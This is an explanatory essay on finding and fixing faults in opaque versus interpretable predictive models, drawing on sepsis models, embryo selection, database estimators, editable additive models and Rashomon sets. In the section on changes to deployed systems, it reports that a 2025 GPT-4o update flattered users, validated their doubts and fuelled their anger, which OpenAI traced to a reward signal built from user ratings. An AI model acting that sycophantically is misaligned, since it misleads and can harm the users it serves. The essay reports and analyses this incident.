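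Once people know what shortcut a model uses, they may be able to correct it even if the model remains opaque. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a way to train a network not to depend on the direction from which an X-ray was taken. The resulting network made better predictions at an outside hospital than one trained in the standard way.

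When nobody knows the cause of a fault, finding it can take a lot of trial and error. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) describe a neural network that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with an AUROC of 0.76. On a second dataset from the same institution, which extended almost a year later, the AUROC was 0.67. To explore the difference, they retrained the network on the second dataset, adjusted the existing network to that dataset, added a penalty that discourages overfitting, and divided the original training data in 200 different ways. In all four approaches, they changed the training and observed the effect on performance. If the model had been a short list of rules, they could have started by checking which rule had stopped working.

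### Entanglement

Complex models also make it hard to isolate the effect of one input. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) call this entanglement and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". If the values of one input change and the model is retrained or updates itself, the weights of all the other inputs may change too.

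Entanglement, where a change in one input can change the weights a model gives the others, affects simple models too. Suppose a model predicts infection from two temperature readings, one from the ear and one from the forehead, both in degrees above normal. The readings nearly always agree, and the model gives each a weight of 1. Then the ear thermometers break and send zeros. A patient 2 degrees above normal used to score 4 and now scores 2. If an engineer refits the model, the forehead reading gets a weight of 2, even though nothing happened to the forehead thermometers.

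In a model this small, the engineer can compare the old and new weights and see that they changed from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2. Retraining a large neural network may change millions of parameters, most of which have no meaning on their own. Entanglement also occurs in transparent models, but it is much easier to see in a model with a few named weights.

A fault in a complex model can also be hard to trace even when nobody retrains it, because the effect of one input can depend on others. In the sepsis score, high lactate adds 3 points for every patient. A more complex model might raise the predicted risk a lot for young patients with high lactate and low blood pressure, but hardly at all for other patients with high lactate. An error in the lactate values would then change some patients' scores a lot and others' very little, and an engineer who tested a few typical patients could miss it. The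 number of possible combinations grows quickly with the number of inputs. Three inputs form three pairs, while 130 form 8,385 (130 × 129 / 2), not counting groups of three or more.

Sculley and colleagues also describe faults that begin with an improvement. A model may have learned from an input that was slightly wrong, and when another team corrects the input without telling anyone, the model's predictions get worse. In the sepsis example, suppose the laboratory's machine had always read 20% too high when the developers chose the threshold of 2. A patient with a true lactate of 1.8 was recorded as 2.16 and received 3 points. After a technician fixes the machine, a patient with the same lactate receives none. The data are now more accurate, so an engineer looking for a broken input might not suspect them.

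Sculley and colleagues also give the example of a shop that changes its product numbers. The developers keep both the old and the new numbers as inputs to the model, which continues to rely on the old ones for some products. A year later, someone deletes the code that fills in the old numbers, and the model fails. With a readable model, the developers could at least have seen that it still used them. But Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly removing each input in turn to measure how much the model depends on it, which also works on an opaque model.

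### What practitioners say about debugging

Bhatt and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from around 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who did not yet use tools for explaining models, and most of them struggled to debug poor performance. They wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs, and some hoped explanations would help them "narrow down where things are broken". Fiddler Labs, a company that sells explanation and monitoring tools, led these interviews, and its role may have encouraged people to talk about problems such tools could solve.

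The other interviewees mostly worked at organisations that had used explanations. The organisations' own engineers were the main users, and they used explanations to debug models, mostly to check the models before deployment. This suggests that people who build opaque models find it useful to know more about how the models work. It is weaker evidence about models that fail after years of use.

One organisation in the study analysed videos of drivers and found a shortcut similar to those in the X-ray study. Its detector for raised cheeks relied on the mouth, because people raise their cheeks when they smile. To reduce such problems, the organisation trained a separate opaque model for each sign of drowsiness, such as closed eyes or yawning, and combined their outputs in a simple model. If the final prediction is wrong, engineers can see which detector was responsible, although they may still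 not know why it failed.

Once a model is in use, the hard part may be working out whether it is at fault. Hong and colleagues interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. One, a lead data scientist, said the "grueling part" was finding out whether the problem was in the model or in the surrounding data systems, and then getting the right people to fix it. A data engineer at a bank said it could take "multiple days" just to see the results of an investigation. That delay came from the amount of data, so it would probably affect a readable model too.

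Sculley and colleagues estimate that a mature system might consist of at most 5% machine-learning code, with the rest moving data in and out. This shows how much can go wrong outside the model, although the share of code doesn't measure the share of faults. Naveed and colleagues write that a visible fault can begin before the data reach the model, in the model itself, in the servers that run it, or in the application that uses its output. They found that detection is largely automated, but people still do much of the investigation. None of their 94 sources covered the whole system.

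A readable model can still help here by letting engineers quickly rule out a calculation error. If the sepsis score has correctly added up the points for the values it received, the fault must be in the values or the rule. This would be especially useful to people who inherit a model. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar and Garcia (2024) report that many of the engineers they interviewed had not built the original model they maintained, and one said that some of his company's models were six or seven years old.

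Practitioners do not always ask for a readable model, however. In *A Human-Centric Perspective on Model Monitoring* (Shergadwala, Lakkaraju and Kenthapadi, 2022), the 13 practitioners interviewed said that users of monitoring systems want clear, unambiguous information they can act on. A message such as "lactate is nine times higher than last week" would meet that request for any kind of model.

The most direct comparison of opaque and simpler methods comes from databases. Before a database runs a search, it estimates how many rows will match, because a bad estimate can lead to a very slow search method. Databases traditionally make these estimates from simple summaries of the data. *Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2021) compared nine traditional methods with five newer ones based on machine learning. The newer methods were more accurate when the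 data stayed the same.

When the data changed, the newer methods often lost this advantage. Wang and colleagues added 20% new rows whose columns were related differently, and measured each model's accuracy while it was being updated. If an update takes 75 minutes and the data change every 100 minutes, the old model handles 75% of the searches. Ordinary database systems updated their summaries much faster and gave more stable results. Complex models therefore have a real disadvantage under domain shift, but it comes from their retraining time and has little to do with readability.

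"Are We Ready For Learned Cardinality Estimation?" tested models that estimate how many rows a database query will match. When a query's range was narrowed from 320–800 to 340–740, the number of matching rows fell, but one model's estimate rose by 60.8%. The paper argues that such models are hard to debug because they can fail silently, and because a developer who sees a large error can't easily tell whether it is an ordinary bad estimate or the result of a bug in the code or training data. With traditional methods, developers know which assumptions cause large errors, such as the assumption that columns are independent.

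DeepDB, one of the newer methods, passed all five tests for logical behaviour because it combines simple summaries through addition and multiplication. It still often did poorly after the data changed, because its quick updates did not capture the new relation between columns.

All of this evidence that diagnosis takes longer with an opaque model is indirect. Bhatt and colleagues and Hong and colleagues report what practitioners find difficult, and Wang and colleagues reason from how the models work. None of them timed people as they diagnosed the same fault in a readable model and an opaque one. Experiments on whether users can spot a model's errors are closer to a direct test, but noticing a wrong prediction is different from finding its cause.

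A fair test would take two models with similar accuracy, one readable and one opaque, plant the same fault in both, and measure how long engineers took to identify it. Both groups would need the same input checks and the same statistical methods for attributing a drop in accuracy without examining the model's internals. Otherwise, readability might get the credit when engineers find a unit change that a simple alarm would have caught. The test would also need to include several kinds of fault, since the sepsis example suggests that the difference could be large for a wrong threshold and close to zero for a change in what fever means.

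## Keeping a failing model in use, or switching it off

When people suspect that a model has gone wrong, someone has to decide whether to keep using it while engineers look for the cause. Leaving it running means accepting some bad predictions, while switching it off means doing without its predictions altogether. Either way, the losses grow the longer the diagnosis takes.

### What a fault costs in a year

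Suppose a hospital gains 10 units of value a week from a working model, loses 5 a week from a faulty one, and gains nothing from one that is switched off. The model develops one fault during the year, which staff take 8 weeks to detect, 6 to diagnose and 2 to repair. The model works for the other 36 weeks, and the hospital gains 360 units from them.

The hospital loses 40 units in the 8 weeks before anyone detects the fault, whatever it does afterwards. If it switches the model off at detection, it loses nothing more over the next 8 weeks, and the year is worth 320 units. If it keeps the model on until the repair, it loses another 40 units over those weeks, and the year is worth 280.

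Now suppose an interpretable model does the same job a little less well, at 9 units a week, but staff can diagnose its fault in 1 week.

| Model and policy | Healthy weeks | Faulty weeks in use | Weeks off | Value of the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque, on until repair | 36 | 16 | 0 | 280 |
| Opaque, off at detection | 36 | 8 | 8 | 320 |
| Interpretable, on until repair | 41 | 11 | 0 | 314 |
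| Interpretable, off at detection | 41 | 8 | 3 | 329 |

If the hospital switches off at detection, the value of the year is

V = h × (52 − D − G − R) − c × D

Here h is the weekly value of a healthy model, c is the weekly cost of a faulty one, and D, G and R are the weeks that detection, diagnosis and repair take. The interpretable model yields 9 × 41 − 5 × 8 = 329 units. It would match the opaque model's 320 if its h were about 8.8 units a week (360 / 41). If it were as accurate as the opaque model, as Rudin thinks is often possible, it would yield 370.

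The result depends on the assumption that the interpretable model takes less time to diagnose. At 9 units a week, that model is the better choice only if its diagnosis takes less than 2 weeks. Each week saved in diagnosis is worth h if the model is off and h + c if it is still running, so slow diagnosis does more harm in a hospital that leaves faulty models on.

Which model is worth more also depends on how often faults occur. The hospital loses value every week from the interpretable model's lower accuracy but benefits from its quick diagnosis only when something breaks. In a year without faults, the opaque model is worth 520 units and the interpretable one 468. Each fault reduces the opaque model's value by 200 units and the interpretable model's by 139. The interpretable model is therefore worth more only if there are more than 0.85 faults a year (52 / 61), or about one every 14 months.

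Detecting a fault sooner can add more value than changing models. If the hospital noticed the fault after 4 weeks instead of 8, the opaque model's value for the year would rise by 60 units, to 380. Switching to the interpretable model would add 9 units.

### When switching off pays

Switching off a faulty model helps only if the model is worse than no model. Suppose the fault reduces the model's value to 3 units a week instead of −5. Keeping it on until the repair now yields 408 units, and switching it off at detection yields 384. Many faulty models probably become less useful without becoming harmful.

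*Diagnostic suspicion bias and machine learning* describes a theoretical risk that a sepsis model could leave a hospital worse off than having no model. Some models may give a patient a low risk score because doctors have ordered few tests. If the low score reassures a doctor, who then delays testing, the model gets no new results and the score stays low.

The hospital also can't be sure at first that the model is at fault, since a jump in alerts may mean that patients are sicker. Let q be the probability that the model is faulty. Leaving it on is then worth an average of 10 × (1 − q) − 5 × q = 10 − 15q units a week. This is positive when q is below two-thirds, so with these figures the hospital should leave the model on unless q is higher than that. Anything that helps staff rule out a false alarm quickly, such as a readable formula or a check on the inputs, is useful before the full diagnosis.

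A hospital can also hide the alerts while the computer keeps calculating the scores. This stops most of the harm and lets the engineers compare new scores with outcomes that the alerts have not influenced.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

The University of Michigan's hospital faced this decision in 2020. It was using the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and Michigan had set it to send an alert at a score of 6.

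Researchers at the university had already compared the model's scores with patient outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, and the model missed 1,709 of these (67%). It sent alerts for 6,971 hospitalisations, of which about 12% involved sepsis. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an alert is most likely to help.

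Epic had reported AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the researcher Karandeep Singh attributed the gap to differing definitions of sepsis. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to that of public health agencies and excluded scores produced after a clinician had acted. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

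A sepsis model's measured performance can depend heavily on how sepsis is defined. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested a later version of the model at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in the north-eastern United States, in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions they used.

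Epic disputed the Michigan result. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company as recommending a higher alert threshold for doctors and nurses, to reduce false alarms. But a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of the cases and would not have changed the AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

None of this shows that the model decayed, because the researchers measured a single period of about ten months and had no earlier Michigan figure to compare it with. The model may have performed this poorly from its first day there. The type of hospital probably contributed. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports a later comparison of several centres, which found that the model performed worse where there were more sepsis cases, more patients with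 several illnesses and more cancer patients. Epic's training data came from 2013 to 2015, so change over time may also have played a part, but the ten-month study can't separate its effect from that of differences between hospitals.

Epic's model is a logistic regression, like the readmission model at Vanderbilt, with a penalty that discourages large weights during training. People can often understand such models, but Epic kept this one proprietary. The case therefore provides little evidence about models that are too complicated to understand.

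Reading the formula could have exposed at least one weakness. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, and doctors usually order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection. A high score may therefore have reflected the doctor's suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Kamran and colleagues, in which the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when the researchers counted only predictions made before treatment began. A doctor who saw antibiotics in the list of inputs could have raised this objection without any data, though measuring the size of the effect would still have required data on outcomes.

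### The pause in April 2020

COVID-19 then changed which patients were in hospital. Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses had reported getting too many alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues later measured the increase in alerts at Michigan and three other health systems in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (2021). They aligned the data from the 24 hospitals by the date of each one's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

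| Weeks from first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, total alerts rose 43% even though the number of patients fell 35%.

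Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so they had fewer of the healthier patients. This explains part of the rise in the share of patients with an alert, but not the rise in total alerts. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the 6,634 who remained would have produced only the original 953 alerts a day, or 14%. The other 410 alerts a day occurred because patients were sicker than before, the model overestimated their risk, or both.

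Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their study whether the higher scores were right. They may have been largely right, since more than a quarter of patients hospitalised in the first wave needed intensive care or died. A readable formula would have shown which inputs were raising the scores, but the hospital would still have needed patient outcomes to learn whether those inputs now meant something different.

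Michigan paused the alerts without waiting to find out. Even correct alerts burden overstretched nurses, and many hospitals had designed their response to alerts around bacterial sepsis, so it may not suit patients with COVID-19. The pause may also have done little harm, though the decision would have been much harder with a better model. The earlier study's 183 patients over 45 weeks average about four a week, so at that rate the hospital would have missed the chance to flag about four patients with late treatment each week.

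The nurses noticed the problem within weeks, without any outcome data. The University of Michigan's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* quotes Singh saying that the number of alerts "felt untenable" to them. A daily count of alerts, which doesn't require understanding how the model works, could also have revealed the problem. The share of patients with an alert had been 9 or 10% for two months, then reached 15% in the second week.

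### Replacing the model

Epic released version 2 in November 2022, more than a year after the Michigan researchers published their results. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it at Michigan and three other health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Michigan's data begin in November 2024, immediately after it switched to version 2. All four systems had used version 1 for live alerts until they switched. Michigan must therefore have turned the alerts back on after the pause, and it was still using version 1 three years after its own researchers published evidence that the model performed poorly.

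Slow diagnosis does not explain this delay. Singh gave his account of the problem in 2021, but Epic did not release a replacement until late 2022, and Michigan took another two years to introduce it. The invented example allowed 2 weeks for repair, which is very optimistic for a product that a hospital buys from a vendor. Dutta and colleagues describe version 1 as having "static coefficients", meaning its weights did not adapt to each hospital. Michigan could change the alert threshold or stop the alerts, but a new version had to come from Epic. Singh called for more open-source models that hospitals could easily test and turn off.

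Other hospitals were also slow to change. According to Epic's figures, 125 organisations used version 1 in May 2025 and 78 used version 2. By August, 95 organisations, which ran 731 hospitals, used version 2, but more than 100 still used version 1.

Epic replaced a simple secret model with one that is harder to interpret. The new version is a gradient-boosted tree model, which adds up the predictions of many decision trees, each built to correct the errors of those before it. Epic also let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients.

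Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four health systems. On the same patients, AUROCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 and from 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2. To compare false alarms, Wong and colleagues set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC of version 2 | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
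|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The same score means different things in different places. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases. False alarms also remain common, and over a 12-hour horizon staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. At Michigan, the test also left out 30% of patients with sepsis, because they developed it within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet. Epic advises against using the scores without one.

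The improvement does not show that complicated models are better than readable ones. Each hospital had tuned version 2 to its own patients, but version 1 was the same everywhere. Epic had also addressed earlier criticisms of how it built the model. Wong and colleagues did not test a logistic regression with the same local tuning, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the trees.

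Dutta and colleagues found similar strengths and weaknesses at Mass General Brigham, where they ran version 2 from March to August 2024 without showing clinicians the scores. At a threshold of 9, it caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all patients, and staff would have had to evaluate about nine patients for each true case. It provided a net benefit only at low thresholds, where a false alarm does little harm. They detected no drift during those months, although the hospitals had trained the model on patients from early 2023. The period was too short to say much about long-term decay.

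Reports that Epic's sepsis model still performs poorly sometimes mix up its two versions. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a 2026 meta-analysis that gave the model an average AUROC of 0.65. Epic replied that the studies mostly tested first-generation models. The figure is relevant to hospitals that still use version 1, but it doesn't describe version 2.

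An editorial quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* warned in 2021 that more complex tools "may present insurmountable barriers to local external validation". This has not happened with version 2, because researchers need only the scores and the outcomes to measure how well a model performs, and they collected both at five health systems. Complexity may still make it harder to find out why the model does worse at Michigan than at MetroHealth. Wong and colleagues suggest that sicker patients and later onset of sepsis explain the difference, but they inferred this by comparing the hospitals and did not examine how the model works.

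### Holding the environment fixed

Some owners of opaque models have a third option, which is to prevent the change. A hospital whose pneumonia model depends on one brand of X-ray machine could keep buying that brand. If this prevented the one fault a year in the invented example, it would save 200 units a year, so the hospital could spend up to 3.8 units a week on it and still have a net saving.

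According to Afnan and colleagues, an opaque model that selects embryos may work only under the conditions in which its developers tested it. A fertility clinic that wants the advertised results may then have to use the same incubators, embryo culture medium and even drug regimens for stimulating the ovaries. They argue that this would give the companies that sell such models a great deal of economic power over clinics and could raise the price of treatment.

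If something does change, the clinic may not find out until its success rate drops noticeably, which could take a long time. Afnan and colleagues give a live birth rate of 26.1% per treatment cycle in the UK. Suppose a fault reduces a clinic's rate by five percentage points. Over 300 cycles, the standard deviation from chance alone is about 2.5 points, so a five-point fall would only just begin to stand out. A clinic that performs 600 cycles a year would need six months to complete that many, and would then have to wait for the births. Pregnancy tests would shorten the wait, but the clinic would still need a similar number of patients.

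With an interpretable model, according to Afnan and colleagues, clinicians could see the basis for each suggestion and give it less weight when conditions differ. This is plausible for the camera example, where the model compares an embryo with one of an obviously different shape. But an embryologist who notices the bad comparison still has to choose without the model's help until someone repairs it or restores the old camera setting. An interpretable image model would probably do more to speed up detection of the problem than to reduce the need for matching equipment.

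Direct evidence is thin on both sides. Afnan and colleagues describe dependence on equipment as a potential consequence, and report no clinic that had to buy new machines because of it. *Moving from subjectivity to standardization* also warns that embryo models may not adapt well to different imaging systems, and says it is not yet known whether a model from one laboratory will work in others. It notes a similar weakness in human judgement, since embryologists learn from their colleagues and from the embryos in their own laboratory.

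The review *A brief history of artificial intelligence embryo selection* reports emerging evidence that opaque models do worse at selecting embryos than more interpretable ones, and notes a lack of randomised trials to confirm that the opaque models work. *Artificial Intelligence in Embryo Selection*, from 2026, still finds little testing of models outside the clinics that supplied the data.

An owner can hold fixed only the conditions it controls. A clinic can keep its cameras and its culture medium, but it can't keep the average age of its patients from rising. Michigan could not have turned away COVID-19 patients to keep conditions stable for its sepsis model. Even with equipment, an owner can't buy an identical replacement once the manufacturer stops making it.

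### When the system changes and the world does not

Models can also fail because their owners change them or the software that runs them. These failures are useful to compare with domain shift because the owner can often undo the change. Two companies that run large language models, which are opaque even to their makers, have published accounts of such failures.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions included in every conversation, which reduced the problem. On Monday it began to restore the previous version,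 which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI repaired the model before it had finished diagnosing the problem. On 2 May it had only an "early assessment" of the cause. Language models learn partly from reward signals, which are scores for their answers, and the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thought that the new signal and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal that limited sycophancy. This resembles the entanglement that Sculley and colleagues described at Google.

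OpenAI could have detected the problem earlier. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI launched the update based on these results, a decision it later called wrong.

Anthropic took much longer to find its faults. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the software and servers that run its Claude models. The first bug began on 5 August 2025 and initially sent 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for much longer texts. On 25 and 26 August, engineers introduced two more bugs, which interfered with how the models choose each token (a word or piece of a word). A routine change on 29 August sent more requests to the wrong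 servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the first bug affected 16% of requests to Sonnet 4.

Users had complained since early August, but their reports looked like the usual variation in feedback. Anthropic opened an investigation in late August and deployed the first fixes on 2 and 4 September. On 12 September, it announced in a status notice, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the causes and taken measures against each. Anthropic began deploying the fix for the first bug about 30 days after the fault started.

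Several things slowed the work. Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so Anthropic's standard tests did not show the decline that users had noticed. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The three bugs also overlapped and produced different symptoms on different kinds of hardware, so some users had serious problems while others had none.

One of the bugs was especially hard to trace. The software used a fast, approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and with certain settings this method returned completely wrong results. A workaround had hidden the problem since December 2024, but engineers removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The bug then came and went depending on unrelated operations, and even on whether debugging tools were running.

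A more readable model might not have helped much, because the faults were in the routing and in the code that selects tokens. Engineers isolated the approximate method by running the same code on ordinary processors, where it gave correct results. Running a file of test patients through a sepsis model before and after an update compares outputs in the same way. Both accounts come from the companies responsible, and outsiders can't check most of the details.

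Anthropic, like OpenAI, undid a change it did not fully understand. Its engineers never reproduced the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4, but they reversed the change there as a precaution. Going back to an earlier version of a sepsis model would not have removed the shift at Michigan in April 2020, because every earlier version had learned from patients who did not have COVID-19.

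## Finding and correcting faults in interpretable models

When no earlier version of a model fits the new data, its owner has to correct or replace the model. With an interpretable model, staff may be able to correct the failed part by hand, without retraining the model. How much they can correct this way depends on the form of the model.

### Point scores

Suppose a lender predicts default with a short score. An applicant gets 2 points for a missed payment in the past year, 2 for using more than 80% of a credit limit, and 1 for having an account less than three years old. The lender converts the points into a probability with

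log-odds of default = −3 + points

An applicant with no points has a 5% risk, one with 2 points has a 27% risk, and one with 4 points has a 73% risk.

When predictions go wrong, staff can inspect the value each item received, the cut-offs, the points and the constant of −3. If an input arrives in a new unit, as the lactate values did in the sepsis score, they change the cut-off. If a recession doubles everyone's odds of default, they add ln 2 (about 0.69) to the constant. An applicant with 2 points then has a 42% risk of default.

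If the credit bureau stops reporting missed payments and the field reads zero for everyone, staff can drop the item. Suppose 20% of applicants used to get the 2 points for a missed payment. The item added 0.4 points on average, so staff add 0.4 to the constant to keep the average score the same. The score is less accurate than before the reporting stopped, because the lender no longer knows who missed a payment, but it underestimates risk less than it did with the false zeros.

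None of these edits requires a training run, but the lender may still need data to know how large they should be. It has to wait for defaults to learn that the odds have doubled. Dropping an item also leaves the other items with points that were set for the full score. People who miss payments often use most of their credit too, so high use should probably count for more than 2 points once the missed-payment item is dropped. The lender would have to refit the score to find out how much more.

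### Decision trees

In a decision tree, each end point, or leaf, holds a prediction. To see why the model refused an applicant, a loan officer follows that applicant's path through the tree. If a leaf's prediction has become too low, the lender can raise it, and the edit affects only applicants who reach that leaf. The lender can also change the cut-off in one of the tree's questions.

A fault near the top of the tree is harder to correct. Suppose the first question is whether an applicant has missed payments. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have, and 120 of these default. Of the other 800, 80 default. If the missed-payment field fails and reads zero for everyone, all 1,000 applicants go down the "no" branch, where the default rate doubles from 10% to 20%.

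The lender could raise every prediction on that branch, but the questions on it suited people who had not missed a payment. A tree built for the mixed group would probably use different questions. Staff can find this fault in minutes by reading the tree, but they need a new tree to repair it properly.

### Additive models

A generalized additive model, or GAM, has one curve for each input and adds up their values:

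g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

E[y] is the expected outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, this is the probability of a yes, and g converts it to log-odds. β₀ is a constant, and each fⱼ is the curve for input xⱼ. Logistic regression is the special case where every curve is a straight line. Some versions, called GA²Ms, add terms for pairs of inputs, which people can view as heat maps.

A user inspects the curves one at a time. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a model of deaths from pneumonia in which a temperature above 41.5°C adds at least one point to the log-odds, which more than doubles the odds of death. Caruana and colleagues centre each curve so that it averages zero over the training patients. A user can then delete a curve without changing the average score, and needs no correction like the lender's 0.4.

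### The asthma rule

The same paper describes a well-known fault that people found by reading a model. In the mid-1990s, an American research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. But on one dataset, a system that learns readable rules produced the rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying.

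Asthmatic patients with pneumonia did die less often than other patients in the records, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatic patients home.

The researchers were sure that the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input and retraining. They still decided against using the networks on patients, because they could not tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received unusually intensive care. They chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct that by changing one negative weight to zero or a positive number.

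About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a GA²M to 14,199 patients from the project. The asthma pattern reappeared, and they noticed two similar ones that the original researchers had not reported. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients had received earlier or more intensive care.

The curve for heart rate revealed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. In the data, 91% of patients had a rate of 0, apparently because someone had entered 0 for normal readings. If a hospital later started recording the actual values of normal rates, the model would receive values such as 80 that were absent from its training data. Someone who had seen the curve could predict this problem.

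The asthma rule came from a misleading pattern that was in the training data from the start, not from domain shift. Whether the rule is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out in slides for a talk that the unedited model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. The case is good evidence that reading a model can expose dangerous patterns before deployment, but weaker evidence about faults that appear after years of use, because nobody had deployed the model.

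### Redrawing the curves

Deciding which surprising patterns to remove takes judgement. *Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets people redraw the curves of an additive model on screen and immediately see how its accuracy changes. It records every edit and lets users undo them.

A physician on the team used the tool on a model that predicts which children need treatment for sepsis. Predicted risk had a peak at a body temperature of about 96°F. The physician smoothed it out because there is no physiological reason for 96°F to be more dangerous than 95°F. Predicted risk also dipped between 103 and 104°F, possibly because doctors delayed treatment at these temperatures to see whether drugs would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip so that children with high fevers would not look healthier than they were.

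In the pneumonia model, the predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, so the team also raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. In a sample of 5,000 patients, this reduced overall accuracy by 0.0004, or two patients, a change that would be easy to miss. But the edit applied to only 28 patients, so it caused errors for 7% of the people it affected.

Doctors also can't confirm that such an edit is right by measuring accuracy on old records, because those records contain the pattern they want to remove. Editing the asthma term might slightly lower the model's accuracy on past patients and still protect future ones.

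Experts may disagree about what to edit. Wang and colleagues asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a loan model that predicted applicants with almost no debt were less likely to repay than those with a little. Five thought this made sense, since people with no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of the five removed the pattern anyway, one to avoid punishing people for having no debt. Another was uncomfortable changing it without asking finance experts.

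One participant worried that people could "just add whatever relationship they want". Another said that removing small bumps from curves had made models more accurate in deployment. This suggests that editing can help with new data, but it is one person's report about their own work.

### Choosing another model that is equally good

When an edit is not enough, as with the tree whose first question had failed, the owner may be able to switch to another model, because many different models often predict about equally well on the same data. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of a murder.

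The Rashomon set contains all models of a given class that are nearly as good as the best one. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, define it as

R(ε) = { f ∈ F : obj(f) ≤ obj(f̂) + ε }, where obj(f) = average loss of f + λ · Ω(f)

F is the class of models, such as decision trees, and f̂ is the best model in it. Ω(f) is the complexity penalty, such as the number of leaves, and λ is its weight. The tolerance ε usually corresponds to a small loss of accuracy, such as 1 to 3%.

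There are far too many possible trees to test individually, but an algorithm can rule out large groups of them at once. Suppose the best tree has an objective of 0.30, ε is 0.02 and each leaf adds 0.01. Any tree with an objective above 0.32 is outside the set. If the finished leaves of a partly built tree already misclassify 28% of applicants, and the tree will have at least five leaves, its objective will be at least 0.28 + 0.05 = 0.33, so the algorithm can skip every way of completing it.

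*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) names algorithms that find these sets of good models for sparse trees, additive models and point scores. According to the paper, each algorithm takes minutes on most problems of reasonable size, which is much longer than it takes to find one good model. When a set is too large to list, the algorithms sample from it or describe it in another way. One algorithm produced a set of 1,365 trees for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, which users could explore on screen.

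If the missed-payment field were lost, a lender with such a list could look for a tree that does not use that field instead of training a new model. This works only if a good tree without the field exists, which depends on whether other inputs carry similar information.

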